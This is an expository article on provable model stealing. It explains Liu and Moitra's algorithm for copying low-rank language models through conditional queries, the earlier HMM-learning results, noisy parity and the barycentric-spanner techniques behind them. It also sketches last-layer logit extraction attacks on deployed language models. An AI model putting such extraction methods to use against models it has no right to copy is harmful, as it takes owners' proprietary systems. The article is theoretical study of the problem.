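# Provably copying a low-rank language model with conditional queries

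## The copying problem and the 2024 theorem

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means reconstructing a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing inside it. Companies that sell access to large language models keep the architecture, training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret. Engineers have found ways to extract parts of such models. Theorists study the narrower question of which kinds of language model an outsider can copy while also proving that the copy is good.

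Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra (2025) answered it for one large family in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. They posted the paper in November 2024, and it appeared at the 57th Annual ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in Prague. The ACM published the proceedings version (pages 1755 to 1761) on 15 June 2025. Their algorithm copies any language model whose table of continuation probabilities has low rank, a condition from linear algebra.

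### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

In this theorem, a copy is a program that produces strings with nearly the same probabilities as the original. It need not be a neural network, and its parts need not correspond to any part of the original.

Recovering weights is a different goal, and so far a much more limited one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) analyses an attack that reconstructs only the final layer of a language model. The attacker reads the scores (logits) that the model assigns to every possible next token. The final layer turns an internal vector of modest length d into tens of thousands of scores, so all the score vectors lie in a d-dimensional space. Once the attacker has made more than d queries, each new score vector is a linear combination of earlier ones, and the attacker uses this regularity to reconstruct the layer.

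Even then, the attacker recovers the layer only up to an ambiguity that no further query can remove. Multiplying the internal vector by any invertible matrix, and the final layer by that matrix's inverse, leaves every output unchanged. Many different sets of weights therefore produce the same outputs, and an attacker who sees only the outputs cannot tell which set the company trained.

An outsider who has only the final layer cannot generate text, because the layers that compute the internal vector are missing. With a behavioural copy, the outsider can generate as much text as they like but may still know nothing about how the original works. Behavioural copying also has harmless uses. In *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, the slides of a talk at Columbia's Data Science Institute, Moitra gives the example of distillation, where a model's owner wants a smaller model that is nearly as good and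 cheaper to store and run.

### A language model as a table

In the theorem, a language model is a probability distribution over strings of a fixed length T, whose tokens come from an alphabet of size O. With two tokens and T = 4, there are 16 strings, so the model is a list of 16 probabilities that sum to one. This matches the more familiar picture of a system that predicts one token at a time, because the probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities.

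The list soon becomes too long to write down, since an alphabet of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 give about 10^470 strings. In *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) therefore require the learner to return a compact description that can be used to compute the probability of any string efficiently. Liu and Moitra's copier must also return a compact description, but one that can be used to draw new strings efficiently.

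The first t tokens of a string are its history, or prefix, and the remaining T − t tokens are its future, or continuation. If the string is xxyx and t = 2, the history is xx and the future is yx.

For each t, the continuation matrix has one row for every history of length t and one column for every future of length T − t. The entry in row h and column f is Pr[f | h], the probability that the model continues h with f. With two tokens, T = 4 and t = 2, it has four rows and four columns, and each row sums to one. Rows are histories throughout. (Kakade and colleagues put histories in the columns, which flips the table and leaves its rank alone. They also include columns for futures that stop short of the full length, but each such column is a sum of full-length ones, so the rank again stays put.)

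The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. A language model has rank S if its continuation matrices have rank at most S for every t. The simplest case is a model that picks each token by rolling the same die. The history makes no difference, so all the rows are identical and the rank is one.

### A machine with two hidden states

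A slightly richer example shows why a very large table can have a very low rank. Take two tokens, x and y, and strings of length four. A machine has two hidden states, A and B, and starts in either with equal probability. In state A it emits x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2. In state B these probabilities are reversed. After each token, the machine switches state with probability 0.1.

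Suppose the machine has emitted some history h. The rest of the string depends only on the machine's current state and new randomness, so h matters for predicting the rest only through one number, b, the probability that the machine is now in state A given h.

Bayes's rule gives b step by step. After a first x, the probability that state A emitted it is 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, b = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next symbol is an x from A with probability 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and an x from B with probability 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052. If it is x, the probability that A emitted it is therefore 0.592/0.644 ≈ 0.919. Allowing for another possible switch, b ≈ 0.835 after xx.

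Now write down what the machine would do from each state if one could see it. These are A's row and B's row. The row for any history is then a weighted average of the two:

row for h = b × (A's row) + (1 − b) × (B's row).

| Starting point | b | future xx | future xy | future yx | future yy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| state A | 1 | 0.592 | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.052 |
| state B | 0 | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.592 |
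| history xx | 0.835 | 0.503 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| history xy | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.358 |
| history yx | 0.567 | 0.358 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.286 |
| history yy | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.503 |

The last four lines are the continuation matrix for t = 2. A matrix with four rows and four columns can have rank four, but this one has rank two. Longer strings don't raise the rank. With T = 100 and t = 50, the matrix has about 10^15 rows and as many columns, but every row still lies in the two-dimensional space spanned by A's row and B's row.

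An outsider cannot observe A's row or B's row, because nobody can start the machine in a chosen state. But the rows of actual histories can be used instead. For instance, the row for xy is 0.40 times the row for xx plus 0.60 times the row for yy. Anyone who has good estimates of the rows for xx and yy, and knows those two coefficients, can predict what follows xy without having studied it.

### Why hidden Markov models have low rank

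The two-state machine is a small hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has S hidden states, a starting probability for each state, and tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to another and of emitting each token from each state. To get the probability of a string, one multiplies the starting, transition and emission probabilities along each possible path through the hidden states, then adds up the results. Moitra calls HMMs, in some sense, the original language model, and traces them to Claude Shannon's 1951 work.

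An HMM with S states has rank at most S, and the proof is the two-state argument with S in place of two. Fix t and a history h. The next state is one of the S states, and once it is known, the history says nothing more about the future. Hence

Pr[f | h] = Σₛ Pr[next state is s | h] × Pr[f | next state is s],

where the sum runs over the S states. Collect the first factors into a matrix with one row per history and S columns, and the second factors into a matrix with S rows and one column per future. The continuation matrix is the product of the two. Each of its rows is thus a combination of the same S rows, and its rank cannot exceed S.

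If a history h has probability zero under the model, Bayes's rule requires dividing by zero, so the row for h is undefined. A copier can still submit h, and different ways of filling in the row can change the rank. Kakade and colleagues therefore treat the conditional distributions as part of the model's definition. For an HMM, they assume that all S states are equally likely after an impossible history, which keeps the extra rows within the same S dimensions.

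The number of states in an HMM is only an upper bound on its rank, and sometimes a very loose one. In the noisy parity problem, a source emits T − 1 random bits and then a final bit that usually reports whether a secret subset of the earlier bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Kakade and colleagues write this source as an HMM with 4T states. But a history affects the future only through the parity of the secret bits so far, so each continuation matrix has at most two distinct rows, and its rank is at most two. Kakade and colleagues also point out that the smallest factorisation without negative numbers can be exponentially larger than the rank. An HMM's hidden states give a factorisation of this kind, because its entries are probabilities, whereas rank allows negative coefficients. A theorem about low rank therefore covers more sources than a theorem about HMMs with few states.

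The 2024 theorem applies to low-rank language models, a family that includes every HMM. It does not cover today's commercial systems, since modern language models are not low-rank in this sense, according to Moitra. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), uses a condition on logits instead. It requires a low logit rank, which is the rank of a table of next-token log-probabilities, shifted so that they average zero over the possible tokens.

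### Queries and distances

The copying problem depends on both the model and the queries the copier may make. Kakade and colleagues introduced the conditional query for this problem. The copier submits a history of its choice and receives one future, sampled from the model's true conditional distribution independently of all earlier answers. If the copier submits xx to the two-state machine, it receives xx about half the time and yy about one time in seven.

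The copier sees only samples, so it has to estimate each probability by repeating the query and counting. The entry for future xx in that row is 0.503, and estimating it with a typical error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 repetitions. Kakade and colleagues also study an easier setting, in which the learner names a history h and a future f and gets the exact value of Pr[f | h]. Liu and Moitra's theorem concerns the harder setting, with samples only. Choosing the prefix is still an advantage there, since learning an arbitrary HMM from random strings alone is widely believed to be computationally infeasible.

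Measuring how good a copy is requires a distance between distributions. The L1 distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences of their entries. For the rows of xx and yy in the table above, it is 0.362 + 0.040 + 0.040 + 0.362 = 0.804.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half their L1 distance. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the example, that event is "the next token is x", which has probability 0.701 after xx and 0.299 after yy, so the TV is 0.402.

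KL divergence, written KL(p‖q), is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is large when q assigns low probability to an outcome that is likely under p, and infinite when q assigns such an outcome zero probability. Unlike the other two, it is not symmetric. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, then KL(p‖q) is about 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The theorem is stated only in terms of total variation, but its proof uses KL divergence at the step where errors would otherwise accumulate.

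### The theorem

The main result of Liu and Moitra, their Theorem 1.3, runs as follows in these terms.

The theorem covers any language model of rank S that generates strings of length T from an alphabet of O tokens. For any accuracy η between 0 and 1, an algorithm using conditional queries outputs, with probability at least 1 − η, a description of a distribution within total variation distance η of the original. Its running time and number of queries are both polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. A second algorithm uses only the description to draw strings from that distribution in polynomial time.

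The parameter η bounds both the probability that the learning stage fails and the error in the copy when it succeeds. With η = 0.01, learning succeeds at least 99 times in 100, and when it does, the copy and the original agree to within one percentage point on the probability of every event, such as a string containing a given word or ending the way it began. In that case, if a single string is drawn with equal chance from the original or the copy, no method of guessing its source can be right more than 50.5% of the time.

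"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of each quantity. When T doubles, a polynomial running time goes up only by a constant factor, while the number of possible strings, O^T, gets squared. The fixed powers in this proof are large, so the polynomial bound does not imply that the algorithm is fast in practice. The copier also has to supply the rank S, or an upper bound on it, because the algorithm takes it as an input.

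Once the learning stage ends, the copy can generate strings without any further access to the original model.

Theorem 1.3 shows that an efficient algorithm exists for every low-rank distribution, with no further condition on the model. Kakade and colleagues had left this as an open problem. They already had a polynomial-time algorithm for conditional queries, but its running time also depends on a quantity they call fidelity, which measures roughly how well-behaved a basis the rows of the continuation matrices admit. Some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity, which makes the bound useless for them, though Kakade and colleagues saw no evidence that such models were truly hard to learn.

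It was not obvious that a short description should exist at all. An HMM has one by construction, and for the two-state machine ten numbers are enough: two starting probabilities, four for transitions and four for emissions. A low-rank model in general comes with no such recipe. Saying that exponentially many rows lie in S dimensions still leaves S coefficients to record for each row, and as Moitra notes, storing them all would accomplish nothing. The way out is that the continuation matrices for neighbouring lengths overlap. If o is a single token, then

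Pr[f | ho] = Pr[of | h] / Pr[o | h],

so the row for the longer history ho is a piece of the row for h, rescaled to sum to one. Coefficients for h therefore lead to coefficients for ho, and a copier that can carry out this update needs to store detailed information about only a few histories of each length.

The algorithm has two parts. The first makes all the queries and learns a description of the model. For each length, it selects at most S histories, called spanning prefixes, whose rows can be combined to approximate nearly all the others. It stores their next-token probabilities and short numerical summaries of how they continue. The second part samples a new string from the description one token at a time. It tracks the coefficients that express the string so far in terms of the spanning prefixes, and after each token it solves a small optimisation problem to move those coefficients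 to the next length without letting the errors multiply.

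## Earlier proofs: what random samples and chosen prefixes allow

Most earlier work on learning HMMs assumed that the learner sees only complete strings sampled from the source and can't choose how any of them begins. Such samples are enough to learn some HMMs, but probably not all. The evidence for this limit comes from the noisy parity problem, which also shows how much a learner gains by choosing prefixes.

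### Noisy parity from random strings

The noisy parity source from the previous section emits n = T − 1 random bits, then a last bit that gives the parity of a secret subset of them (1 for an odd number of ones, 0 for an even number). The source flips that last bit with probability α. The learner sees many such strings and must find the secret subset, or at least predict the unflipped last bit for nearly every new string.

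Without the flips, each string gives one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which positions are secret. With n independent equations, the learner can easily find the subset by adding equations together to eliminate unknowns. Flips ruin this method because adding equations also adds their errors. With α = 0.1, one equation is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of two is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of twenty is wrong 49.4% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss.

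The strings contain enough information to identify the true subset. Take n = 100 and α = 0.1. The true subset predicts the last bit correctly in about 90% of strings, while any other subset is right about half the time. With 1,000 strings, the chance that at least one of the 2^100 − 1 wrong subsets reaches 70% is below 0.00003. The obstacle is computation, because a machine that tests a billion subsets a second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all.

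At this size, a method that takes less computation works. The learner picks 100 strings, solves the equations as if the source had flipped none of them, and checks the solution against the remaining strings. A batch of 100 is free of flips about once in 38,000 tries, which a laptop can manage. But with 1,000 bits, a batch of 1,000 strings is free of flips with probability of about 2 in 10^46. Theorists conjecture that, for some noise rate, no algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in n. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models*, trace the conjecture to Michael Kearns's work on learning from statistical queries. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but Liu and Moitra still described the problem as believed to be hard in November 2024.

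Simple statistics don't help either. Any group of positions that leaves out the last bit, or even one secret position, is distributed exactly like fair coin tosses. If the secret subset has 50 positions, the learner can't learn anything about it by counting pairs and triples. A pattern appears only when the learner looks at all 50 together with the last bit, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 positions from 100.

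This is a problem for HMMs because one with only 4T states can produce these strings. Each state records the current position, the bit about to be emitted and the parity of the secret bits so far, which makes four states per position, or 404 in all for 100 random bits. (Mossel and Roch count only four, since they let the transition probabilities change from one position to the next.)

A program that could learn every HMM from random strings in polynomial time could therefore solve noisy parity. Suppose it returns a copy within total variation distance η of the source, and the user can compute the copy's probability for any string. To predict the parity of a new sequence of n bits, the user compares the copy's probabilities for that sequence followed by 0 and followed by 1, and picks the more probable bit. Each sequence with a wrong prediction adds at least (1 − 2α)/2^n to the L1 distance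 between the copy and the source. The total L1 distance is at most 2η, so the prediction fails on at most a fraction 2η/(1 − 2α) of sequences. With η = 0.01 and α = 0.1, that is 2.5%.

Mossel and Roch use this encoding to explain why some HMMs look hard to learn, but they also prove that a large class of HMMs is easy. Their polynomial-time algorithm learns an HMM from random strings if the determinants of its transition and emission matrices are not too close to zero and no hidden state is too rare. A matrix with determinant zero irreversibly loses some of the information about the previous state. The two-state machine from the previous section easily meets these conditions, with determinants of 0.8 for transitions and 0.6 for emissions, so a learner can copy it without choosing any prefixes. The algorithm's guarantee does not cover the noisy parity HMM, because every matrix in it has determinant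 zero.

### Asking about one bit at a time

Noisy parity is hard to learn because the learner receives random strings and can't choose them. A string with exactly one 1 among its first 100 bits would reveal a lot, because its parity is odd if that 1 is in a secret position and even otherwise. Only about 8 in 10^29 random strings have this form, but a learner with conditional queries can submit one.

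Kakade and colleagues give this as their first example of what conditional queries can do. To test position i, the learner submits the 100-bit prefix with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and the source emits the one remaining bit. With α = 0.1, that bit is right nine times in ten. The noise is independent each time, so the learner repeats the query and takes a majority vote.

Forty queries per position are plenty. The vote can fail only if at least 20 of the 40 replies are wrong, when about 4 should be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

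exp(−2 × 40 × (0.5 − 0.1)²) = exp(−12.8) ≈ 0.0000028.

Adding up this bound over 100 positions shows that, with 4,000 queries, the learner fails to recover the whole subset with probability at most about 3 in 10,000. The exact probability is about 2 in 100 million. For 1,000 bits, 47 queries per position, or 47,000 in all, give the same guarantee. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of bits.

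This is a big gain from a seemingly small change in access, and the access is realistic. Moitra points out in the talk abstract *Model Stealing for Low-Rank Language Models* that people often want to learn from a model that is already trained, which lets them choose a prefix and sample what follows.

But the one-bit trick requires the learner to know that the source is a parity. For an arbitrary HMM, the learner doesn't know which of the exponentially many prefixes are informative. The parity learner also knows how to use the answers to its queries, while a general copier has to turn them into a description that predicts every string.

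### Learning from exact probabilities

Kakade and colleagues proved two general theorems in a 2023 paper, which they revised in February 2024. The first is a warm-up in which the learner has the easier kind of access, to exact conditional probabilities, and can also draw random strings. Their algorithm learns any distribution of rank S to within any chosen total variation distance, in time polynomial in S, T and the reciprocal of that distance. They wrote out the proof for an alphabet of two tokens to keep it simple.

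For each length t, the algorithm keeps a short list of representative histories and an equally short list of test futures. It starts with one of each, treats the representative histories as enough to express all the others, and tests this on random strings until the tests stop failing.

The two-state machine gives an example of a check. With xx as the only representative history at length two and a single x as the only test future, the algorithm has to treat every other row as a multiple of the row for xx. The next token is x with probability 0.701 after xx and 0.460 after xy, so the multiple for xy must be about 0.66. The longer future xx has probability 0.503 after the history xx, so its predicted probability after xy is 0.66 times 0.503, or about 0.33. The true probability is 0.286, so the algorithm adds xy to the histories and the future xx to the tests. The resulting two-by-two table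 has rank two, the same as the full continuation matrix, so the histories at this length are complete.

Each failure lets the algorithm add one history and one test that raise the rank of a small table by one. The rank at any length can't exceed S, so the lists are complete after at most S × T failures. The algorithm often stops earlier, when a large batch of random strings contains no failure. Its predictions are then right on nearly all the strings the source is likely to produce, so the total variation distance is small.

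The procedure generalises L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string, moving between a finite number of states, and then accepts or rejects it. The learner may ask whether the automaton accepts any given string. The answers form a table with prefixes as rows, continuations as columns, and a 1 wherever the automaton accepts the combined string and a 0 elsewhere. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, so L* collects prefixes whose rows differ, along with continuations that tell them apart, and extends both lists whenever it meets a counterexample to its current guess. Kakade and colleagues replace the ones and zeros with probabilities and look for rows that are linearly independent of the earlier ones, rather than just different from them. Angluin's result was already a strong example of queries making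 a hard learning problem tractable, and they wanted to know whether the method would still work when the answers are random samples.

This approach has to change when the learner estimates probabilities by counting. The step from 0.33 to 0.286 was decisive only because both numbers were exact. Estimates will always produce small mismatches, so the learner has to distinguish a new direction in the rows from sampling noise.

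### Learning from samples, and the fidelity condition

The main theorem of Kakade and colleagues covers ordinary conditional queries and alphabets of any size. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in S, O, T, the reciprocal of the desired accuracy and 1/Δ*, where Δ* is the fidelity of the distribution.

Fidelity measures how clearly the rows of the continuation matrices vary in each of the directions they span. To define it, fix a length t and choose a basis, meaning a set of histories whose rows can be combined to give all the others. For each future f, let d(f) be the average of Pr[f | b] over the histories b in the basis. Then build a table G with one row and one column for every history of length t:

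G(h, h′) = √(Pr[h] × Pr[h′]) × Σ_f Pr[f | h] × Pr[f | h′] / d(f).

The sum measures how much the futures of h and h′ overlap. The square root gives more weight to histories that the source produces often. The eigenvalues of G measure the strength of the rows in each independent direction, and at most S of them are non-zero. A distribution has fidelity Δ* if, for every length, some basis of at most 1/Δ* histories makes every non-zero eigenvalue of G at least Δ*. The learner doesn't need to know this basis in advance.

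Dividing by d(f) matters because each long future is very unlikely. The two distinct rows of a noisy parity matrix differ strongly in their predictions for the last bit, but that difference is spread over exponentially many futures, so the sum of the squared raw differences is exponentially small. Relative to d(f), the difference is large again. Kakade and colleagues show that noisy parity has fidelity of at least (1 − 2α)²/2 however long the string is, which is 0.32 for α = 0.1. Their general algorithm therefore handles noisy parity without any parity-specific information. It also handles the families of HMMs for which they knew of efficient algorithms that use random samples.

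High fidelity makes a basis almost trivial to find, because a large enough random sample of histories will do. The proof requires a sample size proportional to 1/Δ*⁸, up to a logarithmic factor. For Δ* = 0.32, that is about 9,000 histories for each length, before constant factors, although two would be enough for noisy parity.

The harder part of the proof is controlling estimation errors. The learned copy computes the probability of a string by multiplying one matrix per token, each of which updates the coefficients of the string so far. Every matrix contains errors. A crude bound on the product allows them to grow exponentially with the string's length, and they must be summed over O^T strings. Earlier proofs for HMMs avoided this by treating the intermediate results as probabilities of hidden states, which add up to one, but a general low-rank distribution has no hidden states.

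Kakade and colleagues instead write the error after each token as a combination of the coefficients of real histories. The probabilities of all possible continuations of a real history add up to one, so this part of the error carries forward without growing. If each update is accurate to within ε in the sense their proof requires, the final total variation distance is at most 2 × O × T × ε, where O is the number of possible tokens and T is the string length. With two possible tokens and strings of length 100, an error of 0.000025 per update gives a distance of at most 0.01.

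This argument works only if every update matrix is accurate in every direction. The learner finds the coefficients by solving linear equations estimated from samples. Solving them involves dividing by the eigenvalues of a matrix of overlaps between the basis histories, so small sampling errors become large in any direction with a small eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue is 2^−50, the estimates have to be accurate to about 15 decimal places. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so this would take around 10^30 samples. High fidelity guarantees that the learner can find a basis whose overlap matrix has no eigenvalues this small.

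### An HMM with exponentially small fidelity

It is easy to build an HMM that fails the condition. One example emits n random bits and then a last bit that is 1 if the n bits match a secret password and 0 otherwise. It needs only about 4T states, because each state only has to record the position, the bit about to be emitted and whether the string has matched the password so far. The rank is two, because all histories that differ from the password have the same row.

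Now look at the histories of length n. The password's row puts all its probability on a final 1, and every other row puts all its probability on a final 0. Any basis must contain the password, because no combination of the other rows gives its row. If the basis has k histories, then d(1) is at least 1/k. The password itself occurs with probability 2^−n, so one of the two non-zero eigenvalues of G is 2^−n/d(1), which is at most k × 2^−n. The definition also requires k to be at most 1/Δ*. Putting these together,

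Δ* ≤ k × 2^−n ≤ 2^−n/Δ*, and so Δ* ≤ 2^(−n/2).

With a 100-bit password, the fidelity is at most 2^−50, or about 10^−15. A running time polynomial in 1/Δ* is then exponential in the length of the string, so the theorem is of no use.

Yet this source is very easy to copy. A program that emits 100 random bits followed by a 0 is within total variation distance 2^−100 of it. A learner would have to try an astronomical number of prefixes to find the password, but it doesn't need the password, because the copy can be wrong about events that almost never happen. Low fidelity here reflects a weakness in the proof method and doesn't measure how hard the source is to copy.

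Kakade and colleagues suspected that this was true in general. They could already find an approximate basis without fidelity, at least for distributions in which no possible next token is too improbable, so only their error analysis really needed fidelity. The natural fix was to ignore the weak directions, as the program that always ends in 0 does. For their analysis to work, what remains would still have to be low-rank, much like approximating an HMM by another with fewer states. They didn't know whether that always holds, and they called it the key challenge.

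They recorded the question as Open Problem 1.6, which asks for an efficient algorithm for "learning any low rank distribution given access to a conditional sampling oracle", where the oracle is whatever answers the conditional queries. Liu and Moitra gave such an algorithm in 2024. They choose stored prefixes that form a barycentric spanner, which keeps the coefficients bounded, and they control the remaining errors with a projection each time the copy emits a token.

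## Choosing a few prefixes that represent the rest

In a model of rank S, a copier can always find S or fewer histories of each length whose rows combine to give every other row. Any such set is a basis. The choice of basis matters only because the copier has to estimate the rows, and some bases need very large coefficients, which multiply the errors in those estimates.

### How a bad basis magnifies errors

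Suppose a machine has two hidden states and the same emission probabilities as the earlier example. Four of its histories, all of the same length, leave it in state A with probabilities b = 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The next token is x with probability 0.2 + 0.6b, which is 0.44 for b = 0.4, 0.50 for b = 0.5 and 0.74 for b = 0.9.

If the copier keeps the histories at 0.4 and 0.5, the row at 0.9 is −4 times the row at 0.4 plus 5 times the row at 0.5. For the next token, this gives −4 × 0.44 + 5 × 0.50 = 0.74, which is correct. If the copier's estimates are instead 0.45 and 0.49, each one percentage point off, the same combination gives 0.65, which is nine points off.

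That is the worst case, with the two errors in opposite directions. Independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the combination is √(4² + 5²) ≈ 6.4 times that of a single estimate. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the copier needs 41 times as many to compensate. The error grows as the two histories get closer. Histories at 0.500 and 0.501 also form a basis, but the row at 0.9 then has coefficients −399 and 400, and the copier needs about 320,000 times as many queries. If it keeps the histories at 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the other two rows are weighted averages of the stored ones, so their errors can't exceed the larger of the two stored errors.

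Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg encountered this problem in network routing in their 2004 paper *Adaptive routing with end-to-end feedback*. A sender repeatedly chooses a path through a network with changing delays and learns only the total delay of the chosen path. This total is the sum of the delays on the path's links, so the sender can measure a few paths and predict the delays of the rest as linear combinations of those measurements. The measurements contain sampling errors, which a badly chosen set of paths can magnify without limit.

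*Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets*, Kleinberg's 2005 MIT thesis, gives an example of how large the coefficients can get. In the example, n + 1 junctions lie in a row and two parallel links connect each neighbouring pair, so there are 2^n paths from one end to the other. Kleinberg constructs a basis of n + 1 paths for which some other path has a coefficient that grows exponentially with n. For n = 100, his formula gives a coefficient of size 2^49, or about 560 trillion.

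### Keeping the coefficients small

Awerbuch and Kleinberg's remedy was the barycentric spanner, a set of vectors that expresses all the others with coefficients of limited size. Liu and Moitra use a version that also allows a small error. A set of vectors v₁, …, vₛ is a (C, γ)-spanner for a collection if, for every vector z in the collection, there are coefficients c₁, …, cₛ between −C and C such that

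‖z − (c₁v₁ + … + cₛvₛ)‖₁ ≤ γ.

The left-hand side is the L1 distance between z and its approximation. C limits how much the combination can magnify errors in the stored rows, and γ is the error that would remain even if the stored rows were exact. In the example, the histories at 0.4 and 0.5 form a (5, 0)-spanner, and those at 0.1 and 0.9 form a (1, 0)-spanner.

The definition allows the vᵢ to be any vectors, but a copier needs them to be rows that correspond to actual histories, because it can only query histories.

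Chen and Moitra (2018) had already used spanners in *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* to learn mixtures of product distributions, where the source picks one of k components at random and then draws each bit independently with that component's probabilities. There too, a basis alone was not enough when the learner worked from sampled data.

### Why a spanner with C = 1 always exists

The collection, however large, contains a spanner whose coefficients never exceed 1 in absolute value. Liu and Moitra call this result folklore, and the proof in Kleinberg's thesis is a few lines long.

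It uses the volume of a set of vectors. Two vectors span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and S vectors span the S-dimensional equivalent. If the vectors are written in coordinates for the S-dimensional space they lie in, the volume is the absolute value of their determinant. When the vectors have many more than S entries, as rows of a continuation matrix do, the volume is the square root of the determinant of BBᵀ, where B is the matrix with the chosen vectors as its rows. *The on-line shortest path problem under partial monitoring* (2007) uses this determinant.

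Suppose the collection spans S dimensions, and let v₁, …, v_S be the vectors in it with the largest volume. They are a basis, so any other vector z in the collection is a combination c₁v₁ + … + c_Sv_S. Now replace v₁ with z and expand the determinant:

det(z, v₂, …, v_S) = c₁ det(v₁, v₂, …, v_S) + c₂ det(v₂, v₂, …, v_S) + … + c_S det(v_S, v₂, …, v_S).

Every term after the first contains the same vector twice, and a box with two identical edges has no volume, so these terms are zero. What remains is Cramer's rule:

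c₁ = det(z, v₂, …, v_S) / det(v₁, v₂, …, v_S).

The numerator is, up to sign, the volume of another set of S vectors from the collection. Its absolute value can't exceed the denominator's, because v₁, …, v_S have the largest volume. So c₁ is between −1 and 1, and the same argument works for every other coefficient.

For a language model, this means that each continuation matrix is the product of a matrix of coefficients between −1 and 1 and a matrix of at most S rows taken from the continuation matrix itself. Unlike the factorisation of an HMM through its hidden states, this one uses only rows that a copier can query, but some coefficients may be negative.

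### Finding a spanner by swapping

The proof doesn't give a practical way to find the set with the largest volume. Ten vectors can be chosen from a list of 10,000 in about 3 × 10^33 ways, far too many to check. In 2005, Kleinberg described it as an open question whether anyone could compute an exact spanner in polynomial time, even with a fast method for maximising linear functions over the collection. An approximate spanner is much easier to find, and one with C = 2 is good enough for the copier.

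The algorithm starts from any basis and looks for a vector z that has a coefficient larger than 2 in absolute value when written in that basis. If it finds one, it replaces the basis vector with that coefficient by z. By Cramer's rule, this multiplies the volume spanned by the basis by the absolute value of the coefficient, so each swap more than doubles the volume. When no such vector remains, the algorithm stops with a (2, 0)-spanner.

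In the four-history example, two histories with probabilities b and b′ span an area proportional to |b − b′|. The table gives this area for each pair, along with the coefficients for all four histories.

| Stored pair | Relative volume | b = 0.1 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −4, 5 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6, −0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 |
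| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

The algorithm starts with the histories at 0.4 and 0.5. Writing the history at 0.9 in terms of them takes coefficients −4 and 5. The 5 is the coefficient on the history at 0.5, so the algorithm replaces that history with the one at 0.9, which multiplies the volume by five, from 0.1 to 0.5. The history at 0.1 now takes coefficients 1.6 and −0.6, and the one at 0.5 takes 0.8 and 0.2. These are all within the limit of 2, so the algorithm stops. To reach C = 1, it would also have to replace the history at 0.4 with the one at 0.1. That would multiply the volume by 1.6, to 0.8, the largest any pair can have.

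With C = 1, a swap may increase the volume by only a tiny fraction, so there is no useful limit on the number of swaps. With C = 2, each swap at least doubles the volume, so the number of swaps is at most the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the largest possible volume and the starting volume.

Kleinberg shows how to find a starting basis that is already fairly good. In d dimensions, his algorithm begins with the d coordinate directions and replaces them one at a time, always choosing the vector from the collection that gives the largest volume. No other set of d vectors from the collection then has more than d^(d/2) times the volume of this starting basis. To see why, consider how the signed volume at the i-th replacement depends on the vector put in position i. This is a linear function, and we can scale it to equal 1 at the vector the algorithm chose. It is then between −1 and 1 on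 the whole collection, because the chosen vector gave the largest volume, and 0 on all the vectors chosen earlier.

Applying all d functions to the starting basis gives a triangular table with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1. Applying them to any other d vectors gives a table with entries between −1 and 1. Each of its columns has length at most √d, so its determinant is at most d^(d/2). The same linear map produces both tables, so the ratio of their determinants equals the ratio of the two volumes.

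The algorithm therefore makes at most (d/2) × log₂ d swaps, which is 16 in ten dimensions and 332 in a hundred. Using C = 1.01 instead of C = 2 would make this bound about 70 times larger. Each swap also takes little computation. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the same algorithm to choosing actions, stores the inverse of the current matrix of basis vectors and uses a short formula to update the determinant after each swap instead of computing it from scratch.

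### Handling noisy rows

The swap algorithm needs changes before a copier can use it on estimated rows. The true rows lie in an S-dimensional space, but errors push the estimates slightly out of it in different directions. A long list of estimated rows will therefore usually span many more than S dimensions. The plain swap algorithm would keep one history for each of these dimensions, most of them only because of the errors in their estimated rows.

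For example, suppose each of the four histories is described by b, 1 − b and a third coordinate for error, which is 0.001 for the history at 0.4 and zero for the other three. An exact spanner now needs three histories, including the one at 0.4, because any combination of the others has a third coordinate of zero.

Liu and Moitra's robust version first removes such directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how far the vectors extend along each. The singular value measures this extent, and its square is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors' components along that direction. If all n vectors lie within a distance γ of some S-dimensional space, at most S singular values can exceed γ√n. The algorithm keeps only the directions with singular values above this threshold, projects every vector onto them, and runs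 the swap algorithm on the projections. It then returns the histories that correspond to the selected projections.

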